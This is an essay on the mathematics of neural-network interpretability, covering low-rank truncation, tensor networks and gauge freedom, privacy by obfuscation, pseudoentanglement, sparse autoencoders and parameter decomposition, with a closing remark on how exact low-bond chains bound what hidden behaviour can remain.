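A low-rank approximation of the activations keeps the directions with the most variance. An on-off feature that is active with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so a rare feature contributes very little. Suppose nine features are each on half the time, a tenth is on once in 10,000 tokens, and the ten directions are perpendicular. Dropping the tenth direction keeps 99.996% of the variance but loses the feature entirely. Features can also have low variance for other reasons. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that methods which favour high variance can miss features that matter to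 the computation.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested what happens when GPT-2 keeps only the highest-variance directions of its residual stream between layers 3 and 8. The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better:

| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
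| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Percentages of variance are misleading here because a few enormous activations dominate the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, compared with about 5% in untrained copies. The experiment still gives a clear reason not to choose directions by variance, although it doesn't identify the features that were lost. Salfati works at a company that develops compression methods.

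In *Beyond Variance*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) halved the rank in Mistral-7B by keeping only the highest-variance directions. Perplexity rose only from 5.24 to 6.12, but accuracy fell from 54.1% to 42.8% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, and from 62.3% to 51.5% on the exam questions of MMLU. They conclude that facts are stored in low-variance directions. Their own method, which also accounts for how sensitive the loss is to each direction, did better, scoring 50.4% on LAMA and 57.8% on MMLU. However, truncating by variance also lowered a reasoning score from 49.8% to 41.2%, proportionally about the same drop as on MMLU, so the damage wasn't specific to facts.

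In a weight matrix, by contrast, a small singular value shows that the matrix amplifies a direction only slightly, but the direction still matters if the activations along it are large. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) found that, in the output matrix that turns activations into token scores, discarding the smallest fifth of the singular directions raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than discarding a random fifth. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) truncated the weight changes in small trained models, which then performed no better than chance even with about 88% of the squared weight left.

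*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) provides the best evidence against the prediction that truncation destroys rare facts. Removing small singular values from a single late layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1%. Most of the gains were on facts that rarely appear in the training data. On their own, the removed components produced common words such as "the", or a wrong answer of the right kind. So the rare facts were available in the large components, and the small ones were interfering with them. Sharma and colleagues searched for the layer and amount of truncation that worked best, and truncating early layers did harm, so truncation isn't a general way to improve accuracy. But the result rules out a simple rule that small singular values hold the rare facts.

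Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (*Small Singular Values Matter*, 2024) suggest that fine-tuning explains the conflicting results. They removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT, an older language model. The final accuracy hardly changed when they did this before fine-tuning the model to answer yes-or-no questions, but it fell sharply when they did it afterwards. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because in Pythia, which they tested without fine-tuning, the smallest tenth in the feed-forward layers mattered more than some of the larger values.

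Rare facts are also fragile under almost any kind of damage. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, pruning and quantization, but not low-rank truncation. Facts with rare answers tended to disappear first under all seven. If truncation also removes rare facts first, that alone doesn't show that they were in the small singular directions. Showing that would require comparing truncation with random damage that lowers overall performance by the same amount.

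Comparisons between singular directions and learned features need similar care. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) extracted 82,525 features from the 18 layers of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity. Only 189, or 0.2%, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of the top 50 singular directions in their layer. This low share may be weak evidence against the SVD, because at most two mutually perpendicular features can pass that threshold for the same direction. If the features are nearly perpendicular, the share could hardly have exceeded about 2%.

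### Roles and fillers

Tensor products do have a place in theories of how networks represent structure. "The dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" contain the same words, so simply adding up vectors for dog, man, biter and bitten gives the same result for both. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which keep track of who does what by multiplying a vector for each word (the filler) by a vector for its part in the sentence (the role), then adding up the products:

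dog ⊗ biter + man ⊗ bitten

If dog and biter are both (1, 0), and man and bitten are both (0, 1), then "dog bites man" is represented by a matrix with one row per filler dimension and one column per role dimension. Its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the rows for "man bites dog" are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying either matrix by the vector for biter gives the vector for whoever is biting. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that both operations are easy for a network to implement.

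Here a cut between fillers and roles is meaningful. Both sentences have rank two and an entropy of log 2, because the filler depends on the role. If a dog bites itself, the same filler has both roles, so the rows are (1, 1) and (0, 0) and the entropy is zero. The entropy therefore shows whether different roles have different fillers, but not which filler has which role.

Feature superposition can occur in these representations too. Reading fillers exactly requires linearly independent role vectors, and three vectors in a plane can't be linearly independent. For example, if three equal-length role vectors point 120° apart and the same filler has all three roles, the products sum to a zero matrix.

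The filler and role dimensions multiply in a tensor product, so fillers with 768 dimensions and ten independent roles would need 7,680 numbers, ten times the width of GPT-2's residual stream. A network has to compress them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses tensor product representations followed by a linear map, which can reduce the number of dimensions. The filler and role indices are then no longer visible in the activations, and splitting the residual stream into binary digits would not recover them. A researcher has to propose the fillers and roles, then fit their vectors and the map to the network.

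Such a fit can succeed too easily, because any set of activations fits perfectly if every word in every sentence has its own role. A more convincing test is to fit the vectors on some pairings of fillers and roles, then predict the activations for the pairings left out. If a network represents "dog" as biter and "man" as bitten in this way, the same vectors should predict its activations when the man bites the dog.

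## Does a short description of a network make it understandable?

A trained network is already a short description of the function it computes. The smallest GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens as input, so a complete table of its predictions would have about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ rows, but its weights fit into about 250 megabytes. Nobody can read those weights as they stand, so being short doesn't make a description understandable. A tensor network would also have to be easier to read than the weights. One obstacle is gauge freedom, which means that infinitely many chains of tensors represent the same function.

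### One function, many chains

Take the function that outputs 1 if two bits match and 0 if they differ. Written as a chain, it has one vector for each value of each bit, and multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives the output. Now insert the matrix X with rows (3, 5) and (1, 2) on the bond, together with its inverse, which has rows (2, −5) and (−1, 3):

| | Original vector | After inserting X |
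|---|---|---|
| First bit is 0 | (1, 0) | (3, 5) |
| First bit is 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Second bit is 0 | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Second bit is 1 | (0, 1) | (−5, 3) |

The outputs are the same as before. Two zeros give 3 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 1, and a zero followed by a one gives −3 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 0. In the original chain the bond index records the first bit, but the 5 in the new chain means nothing by itself, because another choice of X could have turned (1, 0) into any other non-zero vector.

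The standard reply is to fix the gauge by a convention called a canonical form. The usual one applies an SVD at every bond, so the vectors on each side are orthonormal and the bond values are ordered by their singular values. If all the singular values at a bond differ, the only remaining freedom is a sign for each bond value, or a phase if the numbers are complex. *Matrix Product State Representations* proves a similar uniqueness theorem for chains with the same matrices at every site.

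But if some singular values are equal, any rotation among their singular vectors is still allowed. Both singular values of the matching function are 1, so the SVD can equally well give the readable chain or one with the vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The same is true of the GHZ chain. Tensor networks with loops are even harder to put in a canonical form. Orús points out that in a two-dimensional grid one can't choose orthonormal vectors for all the bonds at once, although Valverde and colleagues mention recent work on other canonical forms for such networks.

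### Hiding information with the same freedom

*Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks* (Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues, 2022) uses gauge freedom for the opposite purpose, to conceal what a model's parameters reveal about its training data. It first shows how ordinary networks leak this information. Suppose a unit computes φ(wx + vz + b), where x matters for the task and z doesn't. If z is +1 in every training example, training tends to make v and b cancel, which gives them opposite signs. If z is always −1, they tend to get the same sign. Anyone who has the parameters can then work out z from the signs of v and b.

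One test of this used records of COVID-19 cases. The models predicted the outcome of an infection, and the irrelevant feature was whether the date of the record was odd or even. When 80% of the training records had the same parity, an attacker could guess which parity it was about 78% of the time from either a neural network's weights or a matrix product state's tensors. The matrix product state had only 40 parameters, compared with the network's 614, but its smaller size didn't protect it. Putting it into the SVD form reduced the attacker's success to about 56%, and choosing the remaining signs at random reduced it to chance.

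Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues also construct a canonical form that leaves no freedom in the choice of parameters, in which every small tensor can be computed from the function's values. An attacker who has these parameters can't learn anything from them that querying the model wouldn't also reveal. The researchers compare this to obfuscation in cryptography, which rewrites a program so that reading its code reveals no more than running it.

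This is awkward for mechanistic interpretability because two networks that compute the same function by different algorithms have the same canonical chain, so you can't tell from the chain which algorithm either network uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to match those of the model. A single chain for the whole function generally fails this test. Converting each weight matrix separately avoids the problem.

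Pareja Monturiol and colleagues repeated the privacy experiment with the voice classifier described earlier. Using the original network's weights, a simple attack could almost always identify whether most of the training speakers had English or Canadian accents. After the network was converted to a chain, with random orthogonal matrices inserted on the bonds, an attack on the tensors did no better than chance. They chose random matrices over the unique canonical form because the classifier's outputs also depended on accent, and a form computed from those outputs would have kept the pattern visible. The random matrices don't remove the pattern from the outputs, though, and anyone who has the chain can run it to obtain them.

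*Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues, 2026) uses the same chains both to hide information about the training data and to explain predictions. It studied models that predict whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. An attacker with the coefficients of ordinary logistic regressions could tell which groups of patients the training data included with 93% to almost 100% accuracy. For chains built from those models, the accuracy was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the researchers could still compute from such a chain how strongly each feature affects the prediction, by averaging over all the other features. After rescaling, the results matched the original coefficients almost perfectly.

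There is no contradiction, because these averages depend only on the function and so are the same in every gauge. But attackers who knew that the chain imitated a logistic regression could also estimate its coefficients from the outputs, which raised their success rate to between 75% and 81%.

### High entanglement with a short description

Gauge freedom is a difficulty for chains that are already short. There are also functions that have a short description but no short chain. One is the earlier function of 50 bits whose sign depends on how many joined pairs contain two ones. No order of the bits gives it a short chain, but a list of 1,225 yes-or-no answers, one for each possible pair, describes it completely, and a person can understand what the list means.

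Dividing this function by its norm gives a quantum state from a large family called stabilizer states. A stabilizer state of n spins is the only state left unchanged by n independent operations, each of which flips some of the spins and changes the sign of the amplitude depending on the values of others. In the example, each bit has one operation, which flips that bit and changes the sign once for every joined partner that is 1. Each operation takes 2n + 1 bits to write down, so 5,050 bits are enough to describe any stabilizer state of 50 spins, including those with the maximum entropy of 25 log 2 between the two halves.

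The Gottesman-Knill theorem shows that these descriptions are also practical to work with. An ordinary computer can simulate any circuit that starts from a stabilizer state and uses only a certain set of quantum gates, by updating the list of operations. The set includes gates that create entanglement, so entanglement alone doesn't make a quantum system hard to simulate. However, this structure can be hard to recognise from a different description. *Nonstabilizerness of quantum tensor network states is intractable in two dimensions* (2026) concludes that there is no efficient general way to measure how far a two-dimensional tensor network is from being a stabilizer state.

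### Low entanglement that nobody can detect

*Quantum Pseudoentanglement* (Aaronson, Bouland and colleagues, 2022) constructs states with the reverse problem. The construction picks a random set of spin arrangements, gives each an equal-sized amplitude with a random sign, and sets all other amplitudes to zero. The rank at any cut can't exceed the number of arrangements in the set. With 1,000 spins and 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, the entropy is at most 100 log 2, or about 69, whereas a random state has about 346 at the middle cut.

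Even someone who can measure copies of the state in any way they like will struggle to notice the difference. With t copies and K arrangements, their advantage over guessing is at most of order t²/K, which is about 10⁻¹⁸ for a million copies. A random set of this size has no short description, so Aaronson and colleagues generate the set and the signs from a short secret key. The states still look random to any efficient observer if quantum-secure one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that even a quantum computer can't efficiently invert.

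A state can pass for a random one only if its entropy grows faster than log n, so a chain whose bond dimension is polynomial in n can't. But chains still become harder to recognise as their bond dimension grows. Aaronson and colleagues prove that testing whether a state has bond dimension k, or is far from any such state, takes at least about √k copies of the state.

Someone who has a neural network's weights is in a much better position than someone who measures copies of a quantum state, because they can look up any entry in the network's table. In this construction, looking up a few random amplitudes would reveal the disguise, since nearly all of them are zero. For a single weight matrix of ordinary size, an SVD gives the entropy directly.

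But a full description doesn't always help. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Pseudoentanglement in constant depth*, constructs pairs of quantum circuits that anyone may inspect, yet no efficient method, even a quantum one, can tell which circuit produces more entropy across a given cut. The construction starts from two linear maps on bit strings with few ones. One map sends many such strings to the same output and the other sends them to different outputs, but the two matrices are hard to tell apart if a certain problem about decoding noisy equations is hard.

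A neural network can compute either map. If the assumption is right, then for some networks nobody can efficiently estimate from the weights how much entropy the inputs and outputs share. These networks are built to be difficult, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. They rule out an efficient method for measuring the entanglement of every network's function, but they don't show that the measurement would fail on the networks people use.

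### Larger descriptions with fewer active parts

Interpretability researchers often make the description larger on purpose. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h and computes

f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c

The vector f has many more entries than h, but training keeps most of them at zero while making ĥ as close to h as possible. Each column of D is a direction, which researchers try to label by looking at the texts that activate it.

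The smallest GPT-2 has 768 activations at each position. Suppose the autoencoder for them has 24,576 directions. Explaining a single place in the network then takes about 38 million numbers in E and D, nearly a third as many as in the whole model. But each vector then has a short code. If 32 directions are active, naming each one takes about 15 bits and recording its strength might take 8, for a total of about 740 bits, compared with 6,144 bits for storing all 768 activations at 8 bits each.

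Description length is the total number of bits needed to specify the dictionary, encode every activation vector and correct the errors. A dictionary that contains every observed vector needs only one active direction per vector, but it is enormous and explains nothing. A dictionary of 768 perpendicular directions is small, but typically nearly all of them are active at once. The best dictionary by this measure lies between these extremes.

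Comparing explanations of the same kind by their length is sensible, but the shortest isn't automatically the clearest. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed in 2024 that explanations are compressions that help people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt this view and point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but probably no easier to understand. Good compression can make reading harder, because it removes the repetition that people use to find patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the conjecture is false.

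### Taking the weights apart

Sparse autoencoders describe activations and leave open how the weights produce them. Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

as an SVD does, except that the vectors needn't be at right angles and there can be more pieces than the rank of W. The aim is for the pieces to add up to the original weights while the network needs only a few of them for any given input.

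Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the first version in 2025 on toy networks whose mechanisms were known. The method largely recovered the mechanisms, but it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some of them together. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released a second version the same year, and described earlier methods as too brittle and needing too much computation to use beyond toy models.

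In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a complete language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into pieces. They also trained a second network to predict which pieces the model needs at each position in a text. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position. Many pieces were active on recognisable kinds of text. The researchers could follow computations shared by several attention heads, and they changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand.

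The decomposition isn't a compressed version of the model. Depending on which matrices the 10,000 pieces belong to, they contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the original matrices contain about 28 million. What gets smaller is the part that matters for any one prediction. That part doesn't reproduce the model very well, however:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed to match it |
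|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

The range in the last row depends on how important a piece must be to count as needed. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Bushnaq and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million directions made the model equivalent to one with 10% of GPT-4's training.

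A stricter test weakens the supposedly unneeded pieces in the most damaging combination, because two pieces may cancel each other, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one does damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions, which is zero if nothing changes, was 0.83 after a 20-step search for the worst combination. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the predictions had become useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable. They also found some pieces that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. The researchers nevertheless call the approach more or less ready for larger models in the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

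Parameter decomposition also suggests a different way to deal with gauge freedom. Many sets of rank-one pieces add up to the same matrix, and the method chooses among them by how the network uses them on real inputs. One could choose the gauge of a matrix product state similarly, by finding the matrices X that leave the fewest bond values active on a typical input. For the matching function, this would recover the readable chain, whose bond vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have one active value each. The SVD may produce a rotated chain whose bond vectors have two active values, even though its singular values are the same.

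### A limit on what there is to find

A chain with small bond dimensions can still help someone who can't read its tensors. Suppose a chain reproduces a function exactly and has bond dimension 2 at some cut. The inputs on the left then affect how the output depends on the inputs on the right only through two numbers. This is true in every gauge, so someone looking for interactions across that cut knows they all pass through two numbers, even if the tensors look random. Searching for a readable gauge is also much easier, because the gauge matrix X has only 4 entries at a bond of dimension 2, compared with 10,000 at a bond of dimension 100.

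The same reasoning applies to hidden behaviour. A function that accepts a single 32-bit password has a chain with bond dimension 1 and only 64 numbers, so low entanglement doesn't prevent someone from hiding a password. But a person can check 64 numbers one by one, whereas the weights of the smallest GPT-2 take up enough memory to store about 60 million such passwords.

This guarantee requires the chain to be exact, or at least accurate on every input that matters. A truncated chain with a tiny average error could leave out the password altogether, since the password affects only one input. If the chain is exact, someone who has accounted for all 64 numbers knows that nothing is left to explain. Interpretability methods usually lack such a stopping point. After labelling a thousand features of a language model, for example, a researcher can't tell how many are missing.
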